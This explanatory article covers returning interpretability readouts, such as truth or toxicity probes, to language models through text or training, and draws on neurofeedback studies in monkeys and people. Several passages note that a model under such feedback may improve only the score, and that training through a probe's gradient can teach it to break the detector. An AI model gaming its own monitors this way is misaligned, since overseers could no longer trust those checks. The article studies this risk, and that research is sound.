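# Showing AI Models Readouts of Their Own Internal Activity: Uses and Risks

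## What are a model's readouts, and how can they be given back to it?

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It takes in a passage, computes a probability for every word or word fragment that could come next, picks one, adds it to the passage and starts again. To get these probabilities, the program computes a very large set of intermediate numbers, called activations. Researchers have found ways to extract information from activations, such as whether a statement is likely to be false or whether a conversation concerns something dangerous. A readout is any score, label or description that someone derives from a model's activations. The field that builds tools for producing readouts is called interpretability.

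Readouts usually go to people or to software that raises an alarm, but they can also go back to the model they came from. A developer can write the score into the conversation, where the model processes it like any other text, or use it to adjust the model during training. Both methods resemble neurofeedback, in which a person watches a live signal computed from their own brain activity and tries to change it. The feedback is meant to reduce errors or unwanted behaviour, but it might improve only the score.

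### Activations and directions

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers of fixed length. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, describe two components in each layer. The attention component brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, in practice the earlier ones. The other component, a multilayer perceptron or MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Each adds its result to the existing vector instead of replacing it:

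vector after this layer = vector before it + attention output + MLP output

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. Because it is a sum, later layers can still use what an early layer added. After the last layer, the model converts the sum into probabilities for the next token.

A model produces one such vector for every token at every layer. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B has 80 layers, so a thousand-token conversation produces 80,000 vectors, each with thousands of entries. The model computes new activations for every text, while its weights, the numbers set during training, stay the same between conversations unless someone trains it further.

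Just as three numbers fix a point in ordinary space, the several thousand numbers in an activation fix a point in activation space, which has one dimension for each number. Much of interpretability relies on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that a concept can correspond to a direction in this space, so that the further an activation lies along the direction, the more strongly the concept is present. *Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) describes a simple method for estimating such a direction, which subtracts the average activation over texts that do not show the concept from the average over texts that do. Barez and colleagues find good support for a weak version of the hypothesis, which covers only some concepts, but substantial counterexamples to a strong version, in which directions are the best representation of every concept.

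### How a probe works

A probe is a small classifier that predicts one property of a text from the activations the text produces in a model. Building one requires labeled example texts. Wehner and Fritz (2025) describe a typical procedure in *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*. They record a model's activations at every layer while it writes responses, then average over the tokens of each response to get one vector per layer. A separate program labels each response as toxic or not. They then fit a classifier to each layer's vectors and the labels, and keep the layer whose classifier does best on responses they had set aside.

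Averaging is one way to get a single score from many tokens. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) also consider using only the last token, taking the highest score of any token, and learning which tokens should count for more. All these variants leave the language model unchanged and adjust only the numbers inside the probe.

For a linear probe, those numbers are one weight for each entry of the activation vector and a constant called the bias. To score a text, the probe multiplies each entry by its weight, adds up the products and adds the bias. A logistic function, 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), then maps the sum z to a number between 0 and 1.

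Suppose that activation vectors had only three entries, and that a probe for false statements had the weights (0.8, −0.6, 1.0) and the bias −1.2. A new answer produces the activation vector (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). The sum is

z = 0.8 × 2.0 + (−0.6) × (−1.0) + 1.0 × 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.6 + 0.6 + 0.5 − 1.2 = 1.5

and the logistic function turns 1.5 into about 0.82. The probe therefore gives this answer an 82% probability of being false.

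The weights come from minimising a loss, a number that measures how wrong the predictions are. The loss is usually the negative logarithm of the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. If the answer above is false, its loss is −ln 0.82, or about 0.2. If the answer is true, the probe gave the correct label a probability of only 18%, and the loss is about 1.7. The fitting procedure repeatedly adjusts the weights and bias to lower the average loss across the labelled examples.

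### Measuring a detector

Somebody has to choose a threshold to turn a probability into a decision. Answers that score at or above the threshold are flagged. The ten invented cases below use a threshold of 0.5, and four of the answers are false.

| Answer | Probe score | Actually false? | Flagged at 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.95 | yes | yes |
| B | 0.82 | yes | yes |
| C | 0.74 | no | yes |
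| D | 0.66 | yes | yes |
| E | 0.55 | no | yes |
| F | 0.41 | no | no |
| G | 0.30 | yes | no |
| H | 0.22 | no | no |
| I | 0.12 | no | no |
| J | 0.04 | no | no |

The true positive rate is the share of real cases that the detector catches. Here it catches A, B and D but misses G, so the rate is three out of four, or 75%. The false positive rate is the share of harmless cases that it flags. Here it flags C and E out of six harmless cases, or 33%. Precision is the share of flags that are correct, which here is three out of five, or 60%.

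All of these depend on the threshold. At 0.8, the probe flags only A and B, so precision rises to 100% and the false positive rate falls to zero, but the probe catches only half of the false answers. To compare detectors, researchers often fix the false positive rate and report the true positive rate at that point. McKenzie and colleagues fix it at 1%.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing a threshold. The curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves, and the area under it is the chance that a randomly picked real case scores higher than a randomly picked harmless one. Four false and six true answers make 24 pairs. Of the false answers, A and B score higher than all six true ones, D higher than five and G higher than three, so the probe orders 20 of the 24 pairs correctly and its AUROC is 0.83.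 Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

Unlike the other measures, precision depends on how common the real cases are. If the same probe, at the threshold of 0.5, were applied to 10,000 answers of which only 100 were false, it would still catch 75 of the false ones. But it would also flag a third of the 9,900 true answers, and those 3,300 false alarms would lower precision to about 2%. In *Common statistical concepts in the supervised Machine Learning arena*, a tutorial for medical researchers, Rashidi, Albahra and colleagues (2023) warn against looking at any one measure alone.

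### Readouts other than probes

Unlike a probe, which tests for something chosen in advance, a sparse autoencoder is a tool for finding what a model's activations represent without first choosing what to look for. It learns a large dictionary of directions, called features, and approximates each activation as a sum of only a few of them. The features come without names, so people or another language model label each one by looking at the texts on which it is most active. The readout is then a short list of labelled features with their strengths.

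Other tools produce sentences. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model. One copy learns to turn an activation into a written description, and the other learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original, but it doesn't require the description to be true. The descriptions tend to get the theme right but can get details wrong. For example, a description of a text about a historical dynasty might name a king whom the text never mentions. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) discusses both these tools and activation oracles, which take an activation and a question and write an answer.

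### The readout and its target property

A readout is a score computed from a model's activations to track a target property, such as whether an answer is true. The score can fail to track that property in several ways.

A probe learns to reproduce its training labels, including their errors. For a property like truth, the labels often come from another language model with a search engine, which makes mistakes. A probe can also learn something that happens to coincide with the intended property. If most of the false statements in the training set concern obscure people, a probe can score well by detecting obscure people. Barez and colleagues add that a property may be decodable from the activations even though the model doesn't use it, for example because the information has no effect on later layers. In that case, a change in the score need not change what the model does.

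A readout's accuracy also depends on which property it is meant to measure. *Features as Rewards* (Prasad, Watts and colleagues, 2026) interprets a probe's output as the model's own uncertainty, a kind of belief about whether a claim is correct. When a model is confidently wrong, even a perfect readout of what it treats as true would be a faulty readout of what is true, and feeding it back could not correct the mistake.

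The gap also exists outside interpretability. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training*, an essay on the dispute over these methods, points out that all model training applies pressure to some proxy for the behaviour people want. Proxies differ in how that pressure reaches the model, and explaining the difference requires a few terms from training.

### How training turns a score into a change

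Training adjusts a model's weights to lower a loss. The algorithm computes the gradient, which shows how a small change in each weight would raise or lower the loss, and by how much. It then changes all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. When the goal is to imitate given texts, the loss is high when the model gives the next token of the text a low probability. For qualities such as honesty or tact, there may be no text to imitate, only a way to judge answers after the model has written them.

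Reinforcement learning uses such judgements. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a scoring procedure gives each a numerical reward. If four answers get rewards of 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, the average is 0.5. A common type of algorithm then makes the tokens of the first two answers more probable and those of the fourth less probable, in proportion to each answer's distance from the average, and leaves the third alone. The gradient is computed through the probabilities that the model gave to its own tokens. The reward affects only the size and direction of the change, so the algorithm doesn't require any information about how the scoring procedure produced it.

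Preference learning uses comparisons between two answers to the same prompt, with one marked as better. Developers can use many such comparisons to train a reward model, a second network that predicts which answer a judge would prefer, and then use its scores for reinforcement learning. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does not use a reward model. It adjusts the model's weights to increase the preferred answer's probability relative to the rejected one's, and measures the gain against a reference model, normally an unchanged copy of the model from before training.

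Reinforcement learning can drive a model far from where it began, sometimes into odd text that happens to score well. A KL penalty counteracts this by subtracting from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. If the reference model gives two possible next words 50% each, and training shifts them to 60% and 40%, the divergence is about 0.02. If training shifts them to 90% and 10%, it is about 0.37. A large departure is therefore worthwhile only if it raises the reward by more than the penalty. DPO has a coefficient that serves the same purpose. The penalty applies to output probabilities, so it restrains changes in the activations only indirectly.

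### Five routes back to the model

The most direct way to give a readout back to a model is as text. Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Neurofeedback*, multiply a probe's probability by 100, round down and put the result into the conversation, so the answer in the worked example would come back as "Score: 81". The model receives that number and an instruction to make it as high as possible, but not the probe's weights or an explanation of what the score measures. The text can also be a flag without a number. In the system of Prasad and colleagues, when a probe marks a claim as doubtful, the model is asked to maintain, retract or correct it. The model then learns less about the signal's strength but much more about its meaning. Both methods are forms of in-context feedback, which leaves the model's weights fixed and uses no training algorithm.

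A developer can also have the model write many answers and use a program to keep the one with the best readout. This improves the choice of answer, but the model doesn't receive the scores, so its next batch of answers will be no better or worse. However, if the program inserts the chosen answer into an ongoing conversation, as Prasad and colleagues do with corrections, the model continues from that text and its later sentences may change.

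A readout can also be turned into preference labels for training. Wehner and Fritz sample five responses to each prompt, mark the one with the lowest toxicity score as preferred and the one with the highest as rejected, and run DPO on the pairs. The model's input contains the prompt and the two responses but not their scores. DPO uses only the order of the two scores, so a small difference counts the same as a large one.

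A readout used as a reward gives the training algorithm a number for each answer, again without entering the model's input. Prasad and colleagues run the finished answer through a frozen (unchanged) copy of the original model and apply the probe to that copy's activations. The model in training can then influence its reward only through the words it writes. If the probe were applied to the model in training, a shift in its activations could change the reward even if the words stayed the same.

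The last route is a penalty whose gradient passes through the probe. The developer adds the probe's score to the training loss, and the training algorithm computes how each activation affects it. In the worked example, the score changes with the three entries of the activation vector at rates of about 0.12, −0.09 and 0.15. Lowering the first and third entries and raising the second would therefore reduce the penalty, and the algorithm changes the model's weights accordingly. The model's input is ordinary training text. The algorithm, however, has far more information than the score alone, because it has the exact rate at which each activation changes the score and can use those rates to lower it whether or not the answer becomes any truer. *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* distinguishes the two methods on this basis and says that differentiating through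 a probe gives "strong gradient signals on how to break it". The essay also counts adding or deleting directions in the activations during training as a use of internals, but that practice edits the model directly and returns no readout to it.

### Privileged access

Showing a model its own readouts raises an old question from the philosophy of mind about privileged access. People seem to know some of their own mental states in a way that nobody else does. Aoki and colleagues give the example of hunger, which a person knows they feel without consulting any evidence, while others have to infer it from a face, a remark or a measurement. A language model has privileged access if it has access to its own internal states that an observer who sees only its inputs and outputs lacks.

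Aoki and colleagues turn this into a strict test with two conditions. The first requires that an outside observer with only the model's input and output texts cannot reliably recover the quantity. The second requires that the model can access the quantity because its internal states encode it. The sentiment of a cheerful sentence fails the first condition, because anyone can recover it by reading the sentence. Barez and colleagues state a looser hypothesis, that a model interpreting itself has an advantage over outside analysis of its behaviour.

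Whether a model has privileged access to a quantity depends on the observer it is compared with. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) notes that an observer limited to a single conversation may be unable to work out a quantity that another observer could find by questioning the model many times and tallying its choices. Feedback adds a complication, because any observer with the transcript can also see a score printed in the conversation. If a model merely repeats that score, or writes happier sentences when happier sentences have scored well, it has done nothing that the observer could not have done from the same transcript.

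## Can people and animals learn to control a brain signal they are shown?

People and animals can learn to control many of the brain signals that researchers show them, even the firing of a single neuron, and they sometimes learn within an hour. But not everyone succeeds, and existing connections between neurons make some patterns of activity much harder to produce than others.

### The feedback loop

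A neurofeedback session repeats a short cycle. Electrodes or a scanner record activity in part of the brain. A computer reduces the recording, which may contain hundreds of measurements, to one number and presents it as a moving shape, a tone or a score. The person tries to change the number, finds out a moment later whether the attempt worked, and tries again.

*Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues, 2025), which adapts the method to language models, describes a typical experiment on fear. Participants look at frightening pictures, of spiders for example, while a computer turns their brain activity into a fear score. The researchers first record what happens when participants only watch, then ask them to lower the score using any mental strategy they like, such as imagining a lovely spider.

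Psychologists call this kind of learning operant conditioning, in which a person or animal comes to repeat whatever was followed by a reward. The reward can be food or simply seeing the score move in the right direction. The learner doesn't need to know what the score measures or how the computer calculated it.

### From brain rhythms to single neurons

Neurofeedback began with brain rhythms, the regular rises and falls in voltage that scalp electrodes pick up when many neurons are active together. In the 1960s the psychologist Joe Kamiya trained volunteers to recognise when their brains were producing the alpha rhythm, at about ten cycles a second, and then to produce or suppress it on request. Later researchers took the same approach with electrodes inside the brain. In *Voluntary control of intracortical oscillations for reconfiguration of network activity*, Corlier, Valderrama and colleagues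 (2016) taught seven neurosurgical patients to produce more oscillations of four to eight cycles a second.

A rhythm is a coarse signal, and people can change it in ordinary ways, such as closing their eyes, which usually strengthens the alpha rhythm. Eberhard Fetz tested much finer control in *Operant conditioning of cortical unit activity* (1969). He recorded single neurons in awake monkeys' precentral cortex, a region that helps control movement, and gave the monkey a food pellet when the neuron fired at a high rate. The monkeys usually also heard a sound or saw a display that followed the firing rate. Fetz's University of Washington lecture slides show one such display, a meter whose arm moved with the neuron's firing rate.

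After several training sessions, the monkeys could raise the firing rate of a newly isolated neuron by 50 to 500 per cent. They might have done this simply by moving an arm, so a follow-up experiment, *Operant Conditioning of Specific Patterns of Neural and Muscular Activity*, held the arm in a cast and recorded the activity of four arm muscles along with that of the neuron.

The monkeys might also have been raising the activity of the whole region. In 1973 Fetz and Baker trained a monkey to control two neurons differently, an experiment that *Closed-loop fMRI at the mesoscopic scale of columns and layers* reproduces. *Operant control of precentral neurons* (1980) describes 38 experiments in which two monkeys earned rewards for controlling one neuron while the researchers monitored another on the opposite side of the brain. Both neurons changed their firing when the task began, but the unrewarded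 one showed no further significant change as the monkeys gained control of the other.

### Single neurons in the human brain

*Volitional control of individual neurons in the human brain* (Patel, Katz and colleagues, 2021) reported a similar experiment with 11 people who had epilepsy. Surgeons had already implanted electrodes deep in their brains to find where their seizures began, and fine wires at the tips could pick up individual neurons. For each session the researchers chose one neuron, usually in an area involved in memory or emotion, such as the hippocampus or amygdala. They wanted a clean signal and a resting rate of more than one spike (a brief electrical pulse from the neuron) every two seconds. They did not look for neurons that responded to anything in particular.

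A computer smoothed the neuron's spikes into a continuous firing rate, which set the height of a red square on a screen. Participants had to lift the square above a white line and hold it there for half a second. The researchers asked them to keep still but gave no advice on how to move the square. After about five minutes of practice, participants completed at least 30 trials. The line rose slightly whenever they finished a block of ten quickly enough.

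Every trial continued until the participant succeeded, so the success rate was 100% by design, and a random burst of spikes could end a trial without any deliberate control. Patel and colleagues therefore counted a session as learning only if the neuron's average or peak firing rate rose significantly across trials. By this standard, participants learned in 10 of the 17 sessions, and 7 of the 11 people learned at least once. If the trials were independent, chance alone would produce about one such session in 17.

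A rising rate could still have another cause, such as growing alertness, but the activity of the neighbouring neurons is evidence against this. In the successful sessions, their firing rates did not rise and their activity became less correlated with that of the trained neuron. In the unsuccessful sessions, the neighbours fired slightly more over time and their activity became more correlated with that of the trained neuron. Participants in those sessions seem to have activated the whole group of neurons without singling out the one that moved the square.

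A slow drift in the trained neuron's own firing is harder to rule out. Patel and colleagues did not include sessions with sham feedback, which looks real but doesn't depend on the participant's current brain activity. Such sessions would have shown how often a neuron's firing rate rises over an hour without useful feedback.

### Why some patterns are easier than others

Neurons in a network share inputs and influence one another, so their firing rates tend to change together in certain patterns. Suppose two neurons, A and B, receive the same input and always fire at about the same rate. If we plot A's rate against B's, their activity stays close to a diagonal line, even though the graph has two dimensions. Neuroscientists call the smaller space that a network's activity normally occupies its intrinsic manifold, which in this example is the line.

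Suppose a computer uses the two firing rates to move a cursor. The table shows the cursor's speed under three mappings from firing rates to movement, with positive numbers meaning movement to the right.

| Firing rates of A and B | Original mapping: A + B − 40 | Reversed mapping: 40 − (A + B) | Difference mapping: A − B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 10 | −20 | 20 | 0 |
| 20 and 20 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 30 and 30 | 20 | −20 | 0 |
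| 30 and 10 (off the line) | 0 | 0 | 20 |

The reversed mapping is confusing at first, but an animal can master it with patterns its neurons already produce, using low rates to move right and high rates to move left. Under the difference mapping, none of these familiar patterns moves the cursor. The animal has to make A fire without B, which the shared input prevents.

Sadtler, Quick and colleagues (2014) tested whether this difference affects learning in *Neural constraints on learning*. They recorded from 85 to 91 electrodes in the motor cortex of two rhesus monkeys, which moved a cursor from the centre of a screen to one of eight targets. They treated the activity at any moment as a point in a space with one dimension for each electrode. Each day they estimated a ten-dimensional manifold that captured most of the variation the neurons shared, and set up a mapping from activity to cursor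 movement that the monkey could use easily. Then they switched without warning to a new mapping for several hundred trials. Some new mappings relied on patterns inside the manifold, and others required patterns outside it.

In an account by the US health research agency NIH, Sadtler compared the switch to turning a computer mouse upside down, except that this mouse is inside the brain. The monkeys generally regained good control of the cursor in 42 sessions with mappings inside the manifold, but their performance stayed poor in 54 sessions with mappings outside it. When the original mapping returned, the monkeys were briefly worse at the task if they had practised an inside mapping, but not if they had practised an outside one. This suggests that they had learned something from the inside mappings and had to undo it.

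The outside mappings might have been harder for some other reason, so the researchers chose mappings of both kinds that disrupted performance equally at first and required similar changes in the tuning of individual neurons. The monkeys' hands barely moved under either kind. The manifold is therefore the most plausible explanation of the difference.

The manifold is an estimate. Sadtler and colleagues used ten dimensions, but their later calculations gave between 4 and 16 on different days, with an average of about ten. *Neural manifold under plasticity in a goal driven learning behaviour* raises the possibility that brain activity looks low-dimensional because laboratory tasks are so simple, in which case a richer task might reveal a larger manifold. But the simplicity of the tasks alone would not explain why the estimated manifold predicted which mappings the monkeys could learn.

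The result seems to conflict with the single-neuron experiments, since making one neuron fire without its neighbours looks like leaving the line in the example. Patel and colleagues suggest that their participants failed to control some neurons because doing so required activity outside the manifold, although they did not measure a manifold. The successful sessions are harder to explain, because the trained neuron separated from its neighbours in about an hour. One possible explanation is that a manifold describes only the activity that neurons share. Each neuron also varies on its own, and a large network may have many ways to raise one cell's firing rate that a pair of tightly linked neurons lacks.

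### Old patterns first, new patterns later

A monkey could master a new mapping inside the manifold in more than one way. Suppose the reversed mapping in the example also halves the cursor's speed, so that speed is now (40 − (A + B)) / 2. With its old patterns, the monkey could reach a speed of only 10 in either direction. To get back to 20, it would have to extend its range along the line, firing both neurons at 0 to move right and at 40 to move left.

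Sadtler's group later compared these possibilities in 48 experiments with three monkeys. After learning, the monkeys produced almost the same set of patterns as before, but used them for different movements. This limited their performance. In one experiment, a monkey took an average of 0.88 seconds to reach a target with the original mapping. Just after the switch, it reached only 18% of the targets, in an average of 3.73 seconds. After learning, it reached all of them, but still took an average of 1.88 seconds. The researchers calculated that the best patterns within the manifold would have made the monkeys considerably faster, but the monkeys did not find them in the one to two hours that an experiment lasted.

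Longer practice had a different effect in an experiment that Emily Oby and colleagues, several of them from the same group, reported in 2019. Monkeys practised for several days with a cursor that rewarded new patterns of brain activity. They developed new patterns and used them to control the cursor, according to the team's summary, which Bownds (2019) reprinted in *Re-skilling the brain*. The University of Pittsburgh's *Pitt and CMU Researchers Discover How the Brain Changes* describes the link between the new patterns and the new skill as causal. A causal link is easier to establish with a brain–computer interface than with ordinary movement, because the researchers decide exactly how the recorded neurons move the cursor.

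The order of patterns also matters. The University of Pittsburgh's *neural population activity is a one way highway* describes experiments in which neural activity tended to follow fixed sequences. Orsborn (2025), in *Neural populations are dynamic but constrained*, a commentary on new work about these sequences, concludes that they cannot change rapidly. An animal may therefore be able to produce two patterns but not move between them in whatever order a task demands.

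### People who do not learn

The failure rate in neurofeedback depends on the signal, the amount of practice and the definition of learning. In Patel and colleagues' study, 4 of the 11 participants never learned, but that is too small a group to infer much from about the wider population. Sessions typically lasted about an hour at most, and the researchers think some of those who failed might have learned with more practice.

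The difficulty seems to depend partly on which neuron is used. Two participants each learned to control one neuron but failed with another, so neither was unable to learn. The neurons in the successful sessions also tended to have higher resting firing rates, perhaps because an active neuron is easier to drive further. Patel and colleagues suggest that attention, motivation, tiredness and mood may also matter, but their experiment did not separate these from the choice of neuron.

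Deliberate mental strategies do not clearly help. Patel and colleagues gave no instructions partly because earlier neurofeedback studies had found better results among people who reported no particular strategy than among those who reported one. That comparison doesn't show that strategies do harm, because people who find the task hard may try more of them, while those who improve quickly may never need one.

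A mental strategy makes more sense when someone already knows what drives the signal. In earlier studies Patel and colleagues cite, people controlled neurons by thinking of concepts the researchers had already identified, or by imagining movements. For an arbitrarily chosen neuron, neither the participant nor the researcher knows what to imagine. Trial and error can still work, as it did for Fetz's monkeys, which had only the feedback and the food to guide them.

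### Practice over days and changes to weights

Ji-An and colleagues found that language models could report and control their activations along only some directions, and they compare this limited set to the intrinsic manifold. Animals and people can sometimes control a single neuron precisely. The researchers attribute this to the length of neurofeedback experiments, which usually last for hours or days, long enough for lasting changes in the synapses, the connections between neurons. They liken these changes to updates of a model's weights. The weights of the models they tested stayed fixed, so those models could learn only from examples in the conversation.

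The comparison suggests that the two ways of returning a readout to a model may have different results. In-context feedback might only let a model use activity it can already produce in new ways, as the monkeys did within a session, while training on readouts might create new patterns, as several days of practice did. This is only an analogy, because the monkey experiments do not show what either method does to a language model.

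Fast and slow learning are also harder to separate in a brain than in an AI model. A developer can guarantee that a model's weights stay fixed during a conversation, but the monkeys' synapses could have changed during an afternoon's practice. In some theoretical models, fast learning requires little or no change to the connections within the motor cortex, while in others the necessary changes occur in its inputs. Patel's participants learned to control single neurons in about an hour, so learning to do this does not always take days of practice.

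Monkeys and people also practised differently, making dozens or hundreds of attempts and seeing each result immediately. Ji-An and colleagues gave their models a set of labelled sentences and then a single attempt at control. A model's poorer performance could therefore reflect the lack of repeated attempts as well as the fixed weights. Training a model with a gradient that passes through the probe also gives it far more information than a person gets from a moving square.

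Ji-An and colleagues suggest testing the biological half of the comparison by repeating neurofeedback experiments with drugs that disrupt long-term changes in synapses. If they are right, the drugs should impair subjects' ability to learn precise control of single neurons. If subjects learned it just as well under the drugs, lasting synaptic change could not explain how they differ from a language model with fixed weights.

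## Does controlling the brain signal bring the intended benefit?

Controlling the brain signal has brought the intended benefit in some small laboratory experiments. People who learned to reproduce a particular pattern of brain activity became better at seeing a faint image, or reacted less strongly to something they feared, without knowing what they had been practising. The clinical evidence is weaker. Researchers have tested neurofeedback for attention deficit hyperactivity disorder (ADHD) in dozens of trials, and the average benefit nearly disappears when the people rating the symptoms probably don't know who received it.

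Neurofeedback can fail because a person never learns to change the signal, or because changing it has no effect on the mental state it stands for, such as fear or attention. Either failure is easy to miss because patients can get better for reasons unrelated to the signal.

### How decoded neurofeedback works

Decoded neurofeedback is the closest human counterpart to showing a language model the output of a probe, because the score shown to the person comes from a trained classifier. The person first looks at many examples of a few kinds of image while a functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) scanner estimates neural activity from changes in the blood's oxygen level. The scanner produces a number for each voxel, a small block of brain tissue containing a very large number of neurons. Researchers then train a classifier to predict from these numbers which kind of image the person was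 looking at.

On later days, the person returns to the scanner but does not see those images. The screen shows the same stimulus on every attempt, and the person tries for several seconds to change their brain activity. A computer runs the classifier on the new scan and draws a circle whose size represents the probability of the target image. Participants know that they should make the circle as large as possible, and usually that a larger circle earns more money, but they don't know what its size measures.

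The last step tests something other than the score. Aoki and colleagues illustrate this with an experiment on faces, in which the classifier predicts how much a person likes a face and the final test is whether that person now rates neutral faces as more attractive.

### Training perception without an image

Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues (2011), in *Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback Without Stimulus Presentation*, tried this with ten people. The task was to identify the tilt of a striped patch partly hidden by visual noise. The researchers randomly chose one of three possible tilts as each person's target. Their classifier used activity in V1 and V2, the first areas of the cortex to process what the eyes see. Participants practised for five or ten days. In the first 30 attempts, their brain activity resembled the target no more than expected by chance, but the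 resemblance rose above chance later that day.

After training, participants identified the target tilt more accurately but did not improve on the other two tilts. The gain was statistically significant at one of the four noise levels. Participants whose brain activity had matched the target most in total across all their practice also improved most, with a correlation of 0.87. None of them worked out what the circle represented, and their guesses about which tilt they had trained on were no better than chance.

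Six other people took the vision tests without any neurofeedback and didn't improve, so practice on the test is an unlikely explanation. But they had no sham feedback to make them expect an improvement, so this comparison doesn't rule out an effect of expectation. The comparison between tilts is more informative, because motivation or alertness should have improved performance on all three, and it improved only on the target tilt. With ten participants, the size of the effect remains uncertain.

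Huang (2016), in *Hebbian Plasticity for Improving Perceptual Decisions*, accepts that perception improved but disputes what the participants learned. A voxel combines the activity of so many neurons that very different neural activity can produce the same voxel pattern. This might explain why participants never saw stripes while producing the pattern for stripes. Huang suggests that V1 and V2 didn't change, and that later visual areas became better at using the signals they received. He also asks how anyone could find the right pattern in 180 attempts, the most any participant made in a day.

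The classifier used 239 voxels on average, but Shibata, Sasaki and colleagues point out in *Response to Comment on “Perceptual Learning Incepted by Decoded fMRI Neurofeedback”* that voxels don't vary independently. Ten patterns of shared activity accounted for about 60% of the variation, whereas ten out of 239 independent voxels would have accounted for about 4%. These shared patterns resemble the intrinsic manifold in the monkey experiments. They also make the fast learning much less mysterious, because they leave far fewer combinations to search than the roughly 10^72 there would be if each voxel could go up or down independently.

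The reply also has fairly strong evidence about where the learning happened. Huang's explanation requires the early and later visual areas to be active together, but activity in the later areas predicted less than 5% of the variation in the score. The evidence is weaker on whether different neural activity can produce the same voxel pattern. The researchers show that activity after practice looked much like the activity that real stripes had produced, but only for one participant and still at the level of voxels.

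### Reducing fear without showing the feared object

Koizumi, Amano and colleagues (2016), in *Fear reduction without fear through reinforcement of neural activity*, applied the method to fear. They paired red stripes and green stripes with uncomfortable electric shocks until both colours produced a fear response in 17 healthy people. They measured this response by skin conductance, which rises when a person sweats. Over the next three days, participants looked at grey stripes and earned money for producing activity in V1 and V2 that resembled the response to one of the colours. The classifier's average probability for the target colour was 50% (chance) on the first day, 59% on the second and 57% on the third.

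When the colours reappeared, the target colour produced a smaller skin response than the other colour, and a smaller response in the amygdala, a brain region involved in fear. The other colour is a useful control because time or a general expectation of feeling calmer should have affected both colours equally. But the experimenter knew which colour was the target and could have unintentionally influenced participants. Two of the researchers also hold patents on the method.

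Taschereau-Dumouchel, Cortese and colleagues (2018), in *Towards an unconscious neural reinforcement intervention for common fears*, fixed the blinding problem. The team, which overlaps with Koizumi's, recruited 17 people who strongly feared at least two kinds of animal. A computer picked one animal as the target, and neither participants nor experimenters knew which. Amygdala and skin responses to the target animal fell, but responses to the other animal did not.

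The same experiment addressed an obstacle to clinical use. *Current Status of Neurofeedback for Post-traumatic Stress Disorder* points out that the original method requires researchers to show patients the thing they fear repeatedly before treatment can begin. Taschereau-Dumouchel's team instead mapped everyone's brain activity into a common space and built each person's classifier from the scans of up to 29 other people. In principle, a patient with a spider phobia would therefore never have to look at a spider.

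In *A double-blind trial of decoded neurofeedback intervention for specific phobias* (2024), Cushing, Lau and colleagues then tested the method on people with diagnosed phobias. They planned for 30 participants, but the pandemic left them with 18 for the main analysis. The amygdala response fell by 0.60 units for the target animal and 0.43 for the untreated one, a statistically significant difference. However, the response to the target animal started higher, at 0.50 compared with 0.31, and both ended at about −0.1. So some of the larger fall could be regression to the mean, the tendency of unusually high measurements to be closer to average the next time.

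Participants' ratings of their own fear did not fall. The average for the target animal went from 3.6 to 3.9, a change well within chance. The researchers had predicted this from their earlier results. They suggest that the body's reaction to a threat and the conscious experience of fear depend on different processes, and that a calmer body might make ordinary exposure therapy easier to bear. Pictures may also be too mild a test. But people with phobias usually want to feel less afraid, and in this trial the treatment changed a brain measurement without reducing reported fear.

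Researchers don't yet know whether decoded neuro-reinforcement changes behaviour, such as willingness to approach a real animal. UCLA's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-reinforcement* describes a further placebo-controlled trial that will examine how changes in the amygdala relate to changes in behaviour. PlainTrial's *Unconscious Reduction of Fear Through Decoded Neuro-Reinforcement*, a copy of the registry entry, lists the trial as recruiting, with a target of 60 participants.

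### Why sham feedback matters

Patients in a neurofeedback trial can improve for reasons other than the feedback. They expect to improve, practise concentrating for hours and spend time with an attentive therapist. Many also enter treatment when their symptoms are at their worst, and would have improved somewhat anyway. To separate these influences from the effect of the signal, researchers give a control group the same equipment, instructions and sessions, but with fake ("sham") feedback. If both groups improve equally, the information in the real feedback provided no additional benefit.

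*Amygdala downregulation training using fMRI neurofeedback in post-traumatic stress disorder* describes a trial in which 25 patients listened to accounts of their own traumas and then tried to lower a signal. The signal came from the amygdala for 14 patients, and the other 11 received sham feedback. Thirty days later, the patients who had real feedback had gained more control over the amygdala than the sham group. Symptoms improved in both groups, but not significantly more with real feedback. Without the sham group, the trial would have looked like a success, but it was too small to rule out a modest benefit from the real feedback.

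A trial published in 2017 had a more hopeful result for depression. Kymberly Young and colleagues trained people with depression to raise activity in the amygdala while they recalled happy memories. Their symptoms improved more than those of a comparison group, whose feedback came from a brain region not involved in emotion. Aoki and colleagues cite the trial as evidence that neurofeedback can relieve depression. This design has an advantage over giving the comparison group random feedback, because that group also received a real signal from their own brains and could have had some success in controlling it. The two trials differ in the illness, the direction of training and the mental task, so they don't directly contradict each other.

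### The evidence on ADHD

Most neurofeedback for ADHD uses electrodes on the scalp (EEG). A common method trains patients to weaken the theta rhythm (four to seven cycles a second) and strengthen the faster beta rhythm. This is meant to help them concentrate by making their brain activity more typical.

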